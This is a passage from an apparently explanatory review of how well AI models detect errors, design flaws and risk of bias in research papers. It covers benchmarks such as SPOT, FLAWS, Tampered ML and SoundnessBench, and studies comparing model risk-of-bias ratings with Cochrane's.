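Zubeldia and colleagues ran every reviewer on the 15 unaltered papers in each field and had each flag checked. Their false-positive rate is the share of flags on those papers that were judged clearly false. It doesn't measure how many sound papers a reviewer wrongly flags.

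This choice can make a reviewer look worse when it raises fewer false alarms. With the one-line prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags on the unaltered machine-learning papers, of which 12 were false. With the detailed prompt it raised 69, of which 9 were false:

$$\frac{12}{131} \approx 9.2\% \qquad\qquad \frac{9}{69} \approx 13.0\%$$

The detailed prompt produced three fewer false alarms, but they made up a larger share of the model's comments because the prompt also led it to drop many general comments that were seldom wrong. An editor might care more about the number of false alarms per paper, which fell from 0.8 to 0.6. Neither figure shows what share of papers had a false alarm, since the detailed prompt's nine could be spread over nine papers or all come from one review.

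Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. The checkers judged 30% of the stronger systems' mathematical complaints false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general complaints.

The false-alarm figures are less certain than the detection rates. Before the checks, a model removed tentative complaints and those open to interpretation, so they were never counted. The judges also agreed much less on whether a general complaint was justified (correlations between pairs of judges were 0.32 to 0.58) than on whether a review mentioned a known error (0.90 to 0.93), and no person checked the false-alarm verdicts. Skepthical's figures need particular caution because Zubeldia and colleagues used its mathematics module to check every system's mathematical flags, including Skepthical's, so a mistake in that module could both create a false flag and confirm it.

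### Why other tests give such different scores

In SPOT's May 2025 results, OpenAI's o3, the best of ten models, found only 21.1% of the admitted errors, and only 6.1% of its flags matched an error on the list. A year later, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) reported in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of a set of SPOT errors, while their Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which uses the same model, found 89.7%.

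Much of the apparent rise from 21% to 55% comes from changes to the test. Jayaram and colleagues used only 29 errors, all in equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. o3's 21% covers every type of error, including duplicated images, of which it found none. On equations and proofs alone, o3 found 62.6% when given four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, and warn that the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The newer model might also have recalled some of the errors, because SPOT's papers date from 2024 onwards and a 2026 model could have seen the withdrawal notices in training.

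The comparison between Gemini and PAT is fairer, since the same grader scored both on the same papers. PAT divides a paper into parts, gives the difficult parts more computing time, and merges the reports on each part. It found 26 of the 29 errors, while Gemini found 16 with a single request. In one paper, Gemini accepted a false mathematical claim that PAT disproved by constructing a counterexample.

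Google also offered an earlier version of PAT to authors before they submitted papers to two computer-science conferences. At ICML, a machine-learning conference, 35% of the 733 authors who answered a survey said that it had found theoretical errors that took more than an hour to fix. At STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, 12% of 124 respondents said the same. But only 65% of the ICML respondents and 56% of the STOC respondents found its feedback mostly or entirely factual.

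Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, used a harder test with 713 planted errors, each meant to invalidate a key claim in a machine-learning paper. GPT-5 did best, but found only 39.1% of the errors with ten guesses per paper and 19.2% with three. These figures are low partly because the test used errors chosen for being hard to find, and models' detection rates for errors in general will be higher. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro planted the errors, and Xi and colleagues discarded those that the planting model judged too easy or could find itself, which left only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's.

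People checked a sample of 118 errors from *FLAWS* and judged 110 of them valid. The rest restated assumptions or limitations that were already in the papers. The test has no unaltered copies of the papers, so it doesn't show how many of the other guesses were false alarms.

In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100 errors in psychology papers. It made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked whether the comments that didn't match one of the 100 errors were right. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 errors with fewer than half as many comments. All the systems together caught 93, because they missed different errors, but combining their output would also combine their false alarms.

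All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the details of preregistration (a plan filed before the study begins) and a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a careful reviewer would wonder whether the authors had tried many measures and published the ones that worked, but no system raised the issue. The systems failed at appraisal as well as proofreading, because the same results are weaker evidence if the authors selected them from a larger set.

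| Test | Errors | Newest models tested | Best result from a single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 admitted, in ten scientific fields | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3: 21% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 of the same errors, in proofs and equations | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 55% (90% with PAT) |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 planted, chosen to be difficult | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5: 39% in ten guesses |
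| Litvak | 100 planted, in psychology | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5: 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 planted, in two fields | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5: 69% in astrophysics, 81% in machine learning |

Small specialised models do far worse. Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a detector from a 14-billion-parameter model, along with PaperAudit-Bench, another test that uses planted errors in machine-learning papers. On Zubeldia and colleagues' set of papers, the detector found only 2.3% of the errors in astrophysics and 2.8% in machine learning, the field PaperAudit-Bench covers.

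Most of these tests count every error equally. Teo and colleagues designed their Contradiction Benchmark to separate important errors from trivial ones. They used a model to map how the evidence and methods in each of 257 papers connect to its main claims, then planted 1,164 contradictions at different distances from those claims. Review systems found contradictions more often when they were close to a main claim. The systems may concentrate on the important claims, but authors also repeat their main claims several times, which makes a contradiction easier to spot.

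### Conclusions broader than the study

Nearly all these errors are wrong details or contradictions, which a reviewer can find by checking a calculation or comparing two passages. But a paper whose conclusions go beyond its evidence may have every detail correct. Zubeldia and colleagues planted some sweeping generalisations, but grouped them with other general errors and gave no separate detection rate for them. Tampered ML tests for flaws in experimental design, which are a different kind of fault.

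*Not Search, but Scan* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer to testing whether models can judge if a paper's evidence supports its conclusions. It has 1,800 questions about errors in 715 papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, scored 44.3 out of 100 on "sampling and generalizability" and 28.8 on "inference and conclusions", two of the nine categories.

Those scores are not detection rates. They combine finding the error with citing the right evidence, giving the expected reasoning and not mentioning other errors. The penalty for $n$ other errors is a multiplier:

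$$P(n) = 0.9^{\min(n,2)} \, e^{-0.6\,[\max(n-2,\,0)]^{1.5}}$$

A thorough reviewer could do very badly on this test. If a model finds the target error and explains it perfectly but also lists five other errors, its score falls from 100 to about 4, even if some of the others are genuine.

The best direct evidence on overreach comes from AI-written papers. *Scientist Crew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a team of 30 AI agents that turns research data into a paper and checks its own work at each step. Two people audited five finished papers, two from ScientistCrew and three from a single AI agent. They found one wrong number among the 618 they checked and, among 82 sentences with citations, one whose source only partly supported it. Five of the 179 claims overreached, a much higher error rate than for the numbers.

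The sentences that went beyond the evidence sounded reasonable. One paper said that mislabelled training data "lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers", but the study had tested only one, logistic regression. Another said that a measure of performance did not improve, although one result in its table showed an improvement.

ScientistCrew already had an agent to catch such claims. The agent checked each sentence against a ledger, a list of the claims that the data supported. It matched a sentence about linear classifiers to the entry on logistic regression and accepted the broader wording. When it read the same paper without the ledger, it flagged the sentence.

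Nguyen and Bagci then added a list of what the study had not tested, such as other linear classifiers. The table compares the two versions of the auditor on the five papers.

| | Overreaching sentences flagged | Acceptable sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original auditor | 3 of 5 | 24 of 173 |
| Auditor with a list of untested cases | 4 of 5 | 21 of 173 |

The gain is a single sentence, and Nguyen and Bagci wrote the new rules after seeing the human verdicts, so the improvement may not carry over to other papers. The new auditor flagged only 12% of the acceptable sentences, but 21 of its 25 flags were wrong because so few sentences overreached.

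Nguyen and Bagci also planted six overclaims in one paper, and the original auditor caught all six in each of three runs. The planted claims were much cruder than the natural ones. For example, "not significant at 20% noise" became "significant at every noise rate", which is easy to check against the results. Both sets of claims are tiny, but the difference suggests that planted overclaims can make an auditor look better than it is.

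### How to test for unsupported conclusions

A test of overreach would need papers in which every number, equation and citation is correct and only the conclusion goes too far. The coffee trial from earlier could supply several versions:

| Conclusion | How it goes beyond the trial |
|---|---|
| Evening coffee delays sleep in adults. | It doesn't. |
| Evening coffee delays sleep in adults and children. | The trial included no children. |
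| Any caffeinated drink in the evening delays sleep in adults. | The trial tested only coffee. |
| Evening coffee causes chronic insomnia in adults. | The trial measured how quickly people fell asleep, and did not follow them for months. |

The examiner would have to change the conclusion everywhere it appears, including the title and the abstract. Otherwise a reviewer could find the error by noticing that two sentences disagree, without considering the evidence. The methods and results would stay the same, so the reviewer could still see who took part and what the researchers measured.

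The test should also include overstated conclusions from real papers. Researchers could look for examples by comparing preprints with their published versions, since journal reviewers sometimes make authors narrow a conclusion. Authors may agree just to get a paper published, so experts would need to confirm that the original conclusion went beyond the evidence.

Several experts should judge each conclusion independently, because one reasonable reader might accept a modest generalisation that another would reject. If an AI judge grades the reviews, its verdicts should also be compared with those of the experts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, stress that a judge's agreement with people on one quality doesn't validate its verdicts on another. A judge that is good at recognising a known error in a review may not be good at deciding whether a conclusion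 is too broad.

Each reviewer would read the supported and overbroad versions of a paper separately and say whether the evidence supports the main conclusion. It would get credit for a pair only if it accepted the supported conclusion, rejected the overbroad one, and named the gap between the overbroad conclusion and the evidence. A reviewer that rejected the overbroad version because of a typo would get no credit for that pair, and one that rejected everything would score zero.

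## Judging whether an experiment could support its claim

An experiment can fail to support its claim even when every sentence in the report is accurate. Suppose a team tests whether a new training method makes a program better at finding tumours in X-rays. The team trains one copy with the old method on 10,000 X-rays and another with the new method on 20,000, and the second copy finds more tumours. The report has no wrong numbers or contradictions, so a reviewer looking for the kinds of error that researchers plant in whole papers would probably find nothing. But the extra X-rays may explain the whole improvement. Researchers call this comparison confounded because two things changed at once and the team can't tell from the result which one mattered.

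The team might also measure the wrong thing. If it tests both copies on the same X-rays but reports only the share of images that each labels correctly, that share can rise because the program raises fewer false alarms, even while it misses more tumours. To notice either problem, a reviewer has to work out what else could have produced the result and whether the design rules it out. Reviewers in medicine can follow the set questions in risk-of-bias tools, but models that judge machine-learning research usually have to come up with the questions themselves.

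### How Tampered ML plants a flaw

Ebadian and colleagues built Tampered ML to test this skill separately from proofreading. They started with 981 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had selected for talks or special notice, mostly in 2025, on the assumption that such papers usually contain good experiments. Claude models then did most of the work:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each paper had a testable hypothesis and at least two concrete experiments.
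2. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote an experiment as a proposal. Further checks confirmed that the proposal matched the paper and made sense without it.
3. Opus 4.6 planned a single flaw and edited it into a copy of the proposal, leaving the rest almost unchanged.
4. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 discarded pairs that failed any of four tests. The edit had to depart from everything the paper did, including its side experiments. It had to change the experiment that someone would run. A reader had to be able to detect the flaw without the paper, and no odd wording could give it away.

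This left 1,858 pairs. The two designs in a pair might test, for example, whether safety training changes how quickly an attack on a chatbot gets stronger as the attacker's prompt gets longer. The sound design estimates the growth rate separately at each stage of training. The flawed design estimates a single rate for all stages because this is supposedly more precise, but that assumes training doesn't change the rate, which is what the experiment was meant to test. Because the justification is plausible, the flaw is harder to spot than a missing control group.

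### Choosing correctly in both orders

Because a model must pick the sound design in both orders, guessing scores 25%, and always choosing the first design would score 0%.

Anthropic's Opus 5 did best, with 77.9%. The older Opus 4.6 scored 43%, although it was right 66% of the time when each order counts separately. The difference comes from pairs on which the order decided the verdict. If $b$ is the share of pairs a model gets right in both orders and $s$ the share it gets right in only one, then for Opus 4.6

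$$\text{accuracy per order} = b + \tfrac{1}{2}s = 0.43 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.47) \approx 0.66$$

Opus 4.6 therefore changed its verdict on nearly half of the pairs when the order of the two designs was swapped, and was wrong in both orders on only about a tenth. It had planted the flaws itself, so being able to write flaws did not make it reliable at recognising them.

Ebadian and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that was right in only one order had understood the flaw or been lucky. They had Opus 4.7 compare the model's reasons for its correct choice with a description of the planted flaw. The reasons counted as a match only if they identified the same change and correctly explained why it was harmful.

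| Model | Pairs right in only one order | Reasons matched the planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 86% |

Across 19 models, the reasons matched the planted flaw in 85% of cases. Ebadian and colleagues conclude that the models usually had not chosen the right design just because of its position. The audit doesn't quite establish this. The two texts are nearly identical, so a model that leans towards one design because of its position can compare them, find the altered passage, and criticise the other design's version of it. If the model happens to lean towards the sound design, its criticism will match the planted flaw. Ruling this out would require auditing the other order as well, to see whether the model criticises the sound design just as confidently.

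Order also matters in other kinds of comparison. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges chose the better of two summaries, and swapping the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the effect is strongest when the candidates are close in quality. Order may therefore matter more for pairs that differ by one edit than for an ordinary choice between two proposals.

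Some published figures make the problem look smaller than it is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a position bias of 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model, and only 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on general chat questions. This is how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half. A model that often changed its verdict but favoured the first answer as often as the second would score 0 and still do badly on Tampered ML.

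### Bad reasons for choosing the flawed design

Ebadian and colleagues also read the reasons that models gave for their wrong choices. As described earlier, one model preferred a flawed procedure because the design disclosed it, and another condemned the exclusion of failures when the designs appeared in one order but praised it when the order was reversed. The table shows how other patterns might look in the X-ray experiment.

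| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Takes specific detail for rigour | The flawed design names the exact 5,000 test images that the team will use to choose the program's settings. The model admires the precision, although choosing settings on the test images inflates the final score. |
| Takes convention for validity | The team will report only the best of five runs. The model accepts this because papers in the field often do it. |
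| Repeats the design's own excuse | The team gives the old method very little training time, supposedly to keep the comparison fair, and the model praises its fairness. |
| Misapplies a real principle | The model approves of dividing the X-rays at random, although images of the same patient then end up in both the training set and the test set. |
| Invents a memory | The model defends a choice by recalling that the original paper made it, when the paper did not. |

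The reasons a model gives for its choice may not be what caused it. A flawed design often contains an extra sentence of justification, so a bias toward longer text could produce the same choices, and the model's stated reasons would still be about rigour.

The models did better when Ebadian and colleagues changed the instructions on 896 hard pairs, each of which at least one of three strong models had failed. Naming the type of flaw helped Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro even more than telling them only that one design contained a flaw. In ordinary use, though, people usually don't know in advance whether there is a flaw, let alone what type it is. And when the two designs differ by one edit, naming the type nearly reveals the answer.

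Giving the model separate critiques of each design, with objections sorted into critical, notable and minor, was a more practical aid. It raised accuracy, especially for Opus 4.7, without revealing anything about the planted flaw. This fits the view that models notice faults but weigh them badly. Longer reasoning also helped every model whose reasoning length the researchers could adjust, though the gains were smaller at higher settings. It did not make up for a weaker model, since Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most of the others at their best.

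### Doubtful labels

Models planted and checked the flaws, so some of the "flawed" designs may be sound. To estimate how many, Ebadian and colleagues recruited 92 people with graduate training in machine learning to review 210 pairs, with one reviewer per pair. Each reviewer first chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original, then saw the planted flaw and judged whether it was real and serious. After adjusting for the overrepresentation of difficult pairs, Ebadian and colleagues estimated that 86% of pairs were valid, with a plausible range of 81% to 91%.

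That leaves about 14% of pairs in doubt. If a perfect judge agreed with the labels on every valid pair and on half of the rest, it would score 93%, which would put Opus 5's 77.9% about 15 points below the best achievable score rather than 22. Doubtful pairs were also more common among the models' failures. Reviewers judged 66% of pairs valid when all three strong models missed them, compared with 93% when all three got them right.

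The 86% figure may be too high. Before they saw the answer, the reviewers picked the original design in only 123 of the 210 pairs and the flawed one in 73. After seeing it, they accepted in 46 of those 73 cases that the flaw was real and consequential. Some reviewers had surely missed the flaw at first, but others may have deferred to an official-looking explanation.

Ebadian and colleagues warn against treating the reviewers' first choices as a human score, because the sample favoured pairs that were hard for models. But on the 41 pairs that all three models solved in both orders, the reviewers picked the original only 66% of the time, even with the differences between the texts highlighted. On those pairs, at least, the models agreed with the labels more often than trained people did.

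Ebadian and colleagues filtered out easy pairs, so models would probably score higher on a random collection of flaws. But the researchers regard their figures as optimistic because a real proposal may have several interacting weaknesses and comes without a corrected copy to compare it with.

### One design at a time

In the harder task, models scored each design alone, from 0 to 100. A model got a pair right if its average score over three attempts was higher for the sound design than for the flawed one, so guessing would give 50%. Opus 5 again did best, but with only 68.8%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 67.6%. Every model's accuracy was 4 to 19 percentage points lower than when it chose between two designs in a single order. The pairs a model got right also differed a good deal between the two formats, with correlations of only 0.17 to 0.26.

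Even 68.8% is little evidence of how well Opus 5 would decide which studies to approve. A model that gave the sound X-ray experiment 82 and the confounded one 81 would be counted as correct, although the scoring guide describes anything from 70 to 89 as basically sound. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that scoring has order effects too, because the order in which a prompt lists the possible scores can influence the score. If this shifted every score by the same amount, it wouldn't affect a comparison between two scores from the same prompt, but it could affect a decision to approve a study based on one score.

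Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, directly tested whether models approve sound proposals and reject unsound ones. They extracted 1,099 research proposals, without results, from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They classed each proposal as sound or unsound using the soundness scores that ICLR's reviewers had given the full paper. Twelve models then labelled each proposal, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a strict one that told them to assume low soundness unless the design was clearly strong. The balanced score in the table is the average of the share of sound proposals a model approved and the share of unsound proposals it rejected.

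| Model | Prompt | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | Ordinary | 74.0% | 91.8% | 58.9% |
| | Strict | 19.9% | 36.2% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Ordinary | 35.4% | 74.6% | 69.6% |
| | Strict | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Ordinary | 71.8% | 97.2% | 62.7% |
| | Strict | 27.8% | 66.4% | 69.3% |

On average, the strict prompt made models approve far fewer proposals, both sound and unsound, and did not make them better at telling the two apart. Opus 4.6 did improve, while GPT-5.4, which had been the best of the twelve models, rejected every proposal.

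The conference's reviewers had seen results that the models had not, so some of their low scores may reflect problems that aren't visible in the proposals. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models received. With the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these experts considered unsound. But only one expert judged each proposal, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have agreed.

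Models catch obvious flaws much more reliably than subtle ones. When Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced their datasets and measures with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Real flaws are usually less obvious. One proposal described a speech system that learns from both sound and video but needs only one of them when used, which should let it run with less computing. The planned measures covered speech quality and accuracy, but not speed or memory. GPT-5.4 called the omission important but approved the design anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the plan might already cover speed and memory implicitly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro praised the measures as "universally accepted gold standards".

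This is the same deference to convention seen in Tampered ML, but here the models judged a design on its own. The evidence against the models isn't conclusive, because the proposal does mention comparing efficiency, and the reviewers' objections, as summarized, focus more on unfair comparisons and missing analyses than on missing measurements of efficiency.

Models can sometimes find a serious design flaw in a real study. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), several models independently identified data leakage, where information from the test data reaches training, in a published study of gesture recognition for rescue drones. This kind of leakage leaves traces, such as suspiciously good scores, which wouldn't appear in a proposal without results. But a test on one flawed study doesn't measure how often the same models would suspect leakage in a sound one. *Automatic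 Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), an earlier test on nearly 150 full papers, reached the much less favourable conclusion stated in its title.

A model that is good at finding flaws isn't necessarily good at judging research in general. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which shares Joren and Benton with Tampered ML, tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, and on 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. Other researchers agreed with those preferences about 77% of the time. Opus 5, the best model on Tampered ML, did little better than chance. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The preferences also reflect how important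 and practical a project seems, as well as whether its design is sound. Order also affected the results here, as reversing a pair changed the probabilities that models gave by up to 25 percentage points.

### What a competent judge would get right

A convincing test would give a model one design and one claim, and ask whether the experiment could support the claim if everything went to plan. The examiner would write several versions of each experiment and show each in a separate conversation. For the X-ray experiment, they could be:

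| Design | Claim | Could it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods get 20,000 X-rays. | The new method finds more tumours. | Yes |
| The old method gets 10,000 X-rays and the new one 20,000. | The new method finds more tumours. | No |
| The same unequal design, with the inequality disclosed and every step described in detail. | The new method finds more tumours. | No |
| Both methods get 20,000 X-rays, and the team uses an unfamiliar but valid way of counting tumours found. | The new method finds more tumours. | Yes |
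| The old method gets 10,000 X-rays and the new one 20,000. | The new method with 20,000 X-rays finds more tumours than the old one with 10,000. | Yes |

The third version tests whether a model mistakes detail or candour for soundness, and the fourth tests whether it distrusts anything unconventional. The fifth has the same design as the second but makes a narrower claim, which the design can support. A model would get credit only if it judged all five correctly and, for the two inadequate designs, named the unequal numbers of X-rays as the reason. A model that approved or rejected every version would get no credit, and one that guessed would get all five verdicts right about 3% of the time.

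Experts would take the same test without seeing the intended answers, because the reviewers of Tampered ML often changed their minds after seeing them. Researchers could sometimes settle any remaining disagreements by running the experiment with and without the suspected flaw. If the new method's advantage disappeared once both methods had the same number of X-rays, the flaw was serious, even if the original design had looked reasonable.

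## Rating medical evidence with GRADE and risk-of-bias tools

Medical reviewers work from set questions, and Cochrane has published their ratings of thousands of trials. Researchers can therefore give a model the same task and often see which question it disagrees with the experts on.

### Four questions about missing data

RoB 2, the current risk-of-bias tool, has four questions about missing outcome data. Suppose the coffee trial put 200 people in each group, and the sleep monitors recorded 194 people in the decaffeinated group but only 170 in the coffee group.

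| Question | Answer for the coffee trial | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Are there data for nearly everyone? | No. The trial lost 36 people out of 400. | "Yes" would mean low risk. |
| Is there evidence that the gaps did not bias the result? | No. The researchers never checked how far the missing people could change the average. | "Yes" would mean low risk. |
| Could a person's sleep have affected whether their data are missing? | Yes. Someone lying awake may take off an uncomfortable monitor. | "No" would mean low risk. |
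| Is it likely that it did? | Yes. Five times as many people are missing from the coffee group. | "Yes" means high risk, and "no" means some concerns. |

The rating is high risk because the coffee group has probably lost its worst sleepers, so the trial may understate the delay. If a faulty batch of monitors explained all 36 gaps, the third answer would be "no" and the rating would be low, even though just as many people would be missing. The first question is mostly arithmetic, while the last two require judging why people drop out.

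Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, struggled with both kinds of question. It often misread how many people had entered or finished a trial, calculated the wrong share of missing data and carried the mistake into the later questions. It averaged 83% on individual questions across the whole tool, but scored 70% or less on the last two in this domain.

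The test used 40 trials that Cochrane reviewers had already rated. Three experienced reviewers also rated them and agreed on joint ratings. The table shows how often Claude and these three reviewers each matched Cochrane's domain ratings. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the score from giving every trial the most common rating. The domain on departures from the intended treatment has two versions, one for the effect of being assigned a treatment and one for the effect of sticking to it. Each version covers 20 trials.

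| Domain | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Three reviewers | Most common rating every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 75% | 80% | 65% |
| Departures from treatment (assigned) | 57.5% | 85% | 50% |
| Departures from treatment (sticking to it) | 50% | 95% | 90% |
| Missing data | 70% | 85% | 60% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 67.5% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Selective reporting | 73.8% | 77.5% | 52.5% |

Claude usually beat a baseline that read nothing by a modest margin, but it did worse than the baseline in two domains. In one of these, outcome measurement, the three human reviewers did no better than Claude. Most of their disagreements with Cochrane concerned trials in which patients knew which treatment they had received and reported their own symptoms to staff who didn't know. Some Cochrane reviewers thought it was enough to keep the staff unaware. The three reviewers disagreed, and their view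 seems sounder because the patients were assessing the outcome themselves.

Claude also broke RoB 2's rules for turning answers into domain ratings. When Huang, Lai and colleagues replaced Claude's domain ratings with those RoB 2's algorithm produced from its answers, agreement with the three reviewers on adherence to treatment rose from 55% to 95%. However, the reviewers had rated 19 of those 20 trials as high risk, so rating every trial as high risk would also have scored 95%.

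Newer models have the same weakness. In LogiMed-RoB, a 2026 test of risk-of-bias ratings, Huang and colleagues compared each model's domain ratings with the ones the algorithm gives for the model's own answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's domain ratings were consistent with its answers 88% of the time, but it got from the first question to the overall rating without a contradiction in only 45% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 30% and GPT 5.1 in 24%. Huang and colleagues call this a "catastrophic Error Compounding Effect".

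The arithmetic is less alarming. Multiplying Gemini's rates for the five domains gives almost exactly the share of cases (46.75%) in which all five were consistent:

$$0.951 \times 0.585 \times 0.879 \times 0.975 \times 0.991 \approx 0.47$$

Most of the loss comes from the 0.585 for departures from the intended treatment. Without that domain, the product would be 0.81. Anyone building a tool can avoid the problem by asking the model only for the answers and having a program apply the algorithm, which it can do without error. The measure also checks only consistency, so a model that misread every trial could score 100% as long as its ratings followed from its misreadings.

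### Overall ratings of single trials

Several teams have compared models' overall ratings with published ones. Rose and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o only the methods section of each trial. In *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025) gave Claude the full report and, where one existed, the protocol or registration. They also described the steps of RoB 2 without naming it, to make Claude less likely to recall Cochrane's ratings. In *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, Taneri (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on trials from eight Cochrane reviews.

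Two later studies used more advanced models. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3, following a preregistered plan. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared o3's ratings with those of the original reviewers of the trials and those of its own panel, which had not seen the reviewers' ratings.

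| Study | Model | Trials | Tool | Compared with | Same overall rating | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | 75 | Cochrane's 2011 tool | Cochrane reviews | 51% | 0.22 |
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2 | 100 | RoB 2 | Cochrane reviews | 41% | 0.22 |
| Taneri | ChatGPT-4o | 84 | RoB 2 | Cochrane reviews | 59% | 0.51 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Four models | 100 | Cochrane's 2011 tool | Cochrane reviews | | 0.27 to 0.39 |
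| | | 100 | RoB 2 | Reviews in leading journals | | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | o3 | 50 | RoB 2 | Original review authors | 36% | 0.14 |
| | | | | The study's own panel | 46% | 0.23 |

Taneri's 0.51 stands out largely because it is a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when one rater chooses "some concerns" and the other "high". Rose and colleagues used unweighted kappa, which would be about 0.33 for Taneri's counts. Taneri's result also depends heavily on how one team of reviewers rated similar trials, because 60 of the 84 trials came from one review of exercise for Parkinson's disease.

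The percentages are even less informative than the kappas. Cochrane's reviewers had rated 53 of Rose and colleagues' 75 trials as high risk, so a person who rated all 75 as high risk would have agreed with them 71% of the time, compared with 51% for ChatGPT. The same approach would have narrowly outscored ChatGPT in Taneri's study and o3 in Gandhi and colleagues' comparison with their panel. It would also have matched the original authors more often than the panel did, by 56% to 54%.

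ChatGPT-4o was lenient in Rose and colleagues' study. Cochrane's reviewers had given the same rating to 28 of the 30 trials it called high risk, but they had also rated half of the 24 trials it called low risk as high risk. This suggests that its high-risk ratings are useful as warnings, but its low-risk ratings should not be relied on. However, ChatGPT did not see the results sections, where trials usually report dropouts. Claude 2 had the whole report and was also lenient. In 16 of its 18 most serious disagreements with Cochrane about a domain, it rated the risk "low" and Cochrane rated it "high".

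In contrast, o3 was severe, rating 34% of the trials in Gandhi and colleagues' study as high risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the original authors. The extra severity did not make it better at finding the trials that the panel rated as high risk. It caught five of those 11 and also rated 12 of the other 39 as high risk. Nyrhi and colleagues also found that models reported problems too often when using RoB 2.

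The instructions may be part of the problem. Gandhi and colleagues told o3 to rely only on what the report stated and not to speculate, but RoB 2 lets reviewers make reasonable guesses about missing details. A model that isn't allowed to guess will treat every omission as a concern. Omissions were common in Nyrhi and colleagues' study because the models failed to fetch publicly available trial protocols, even after identifying the registration number.

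### Results from newer models

Most of these models are now outdated, and the results for newer ones are mixed. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, used a program to write and refine prompts for the small models GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini. The models' accuracy on 100 trials was 80% for whether the random sequence was properly generated but only 30% for missing data. The missing-data ratings were far too severe. Of the trials that human reviewers had rated low risk, the models gave only 19% the same rating. Each prompt had been tuned on equal numbers of low, unclear and high-risk examples, which may have biased the models toward finding more problems than the test trials contained.

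*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (2026) suggests that models now tend to notice when a trial has a problem but misjudge how serious it is. The study had three models rate trials from a Cochrane review. When it reduced the ratings to two categories, the models matched the reviewers about 93% to 98% of the time on randomisation and selective reporting, but they matched the exact rating much less often. This fits the view that models are better at reading evidence than at weighing it, although part of the gap arises because two categories leave fewer ways to disagree than three.

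Some teams are training models specifically to assess risk of bias. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one such model, TRoB-1, whose judgements reviewers can trace back to the trial report. Such training could make a model follow one team's conventions more closely, which would raise its agreement with that team even if the conventions were poor.

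### How often experts agree

A model's low agreement with experts is hard to interpret when experts disagree with each other. In one experiment described by Eisele-Metzger and colleagues, four people rated 70 trials about unrelated topics with RoB 2, and their kappa for the overall rating was 0.16, lower than Claude 2's agreement with Cochrane. Sahu (2026), in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, raises this as an objection to the Claude 2 study and adds that the human kappas for single domains ranged from 0.04 to 0.45.

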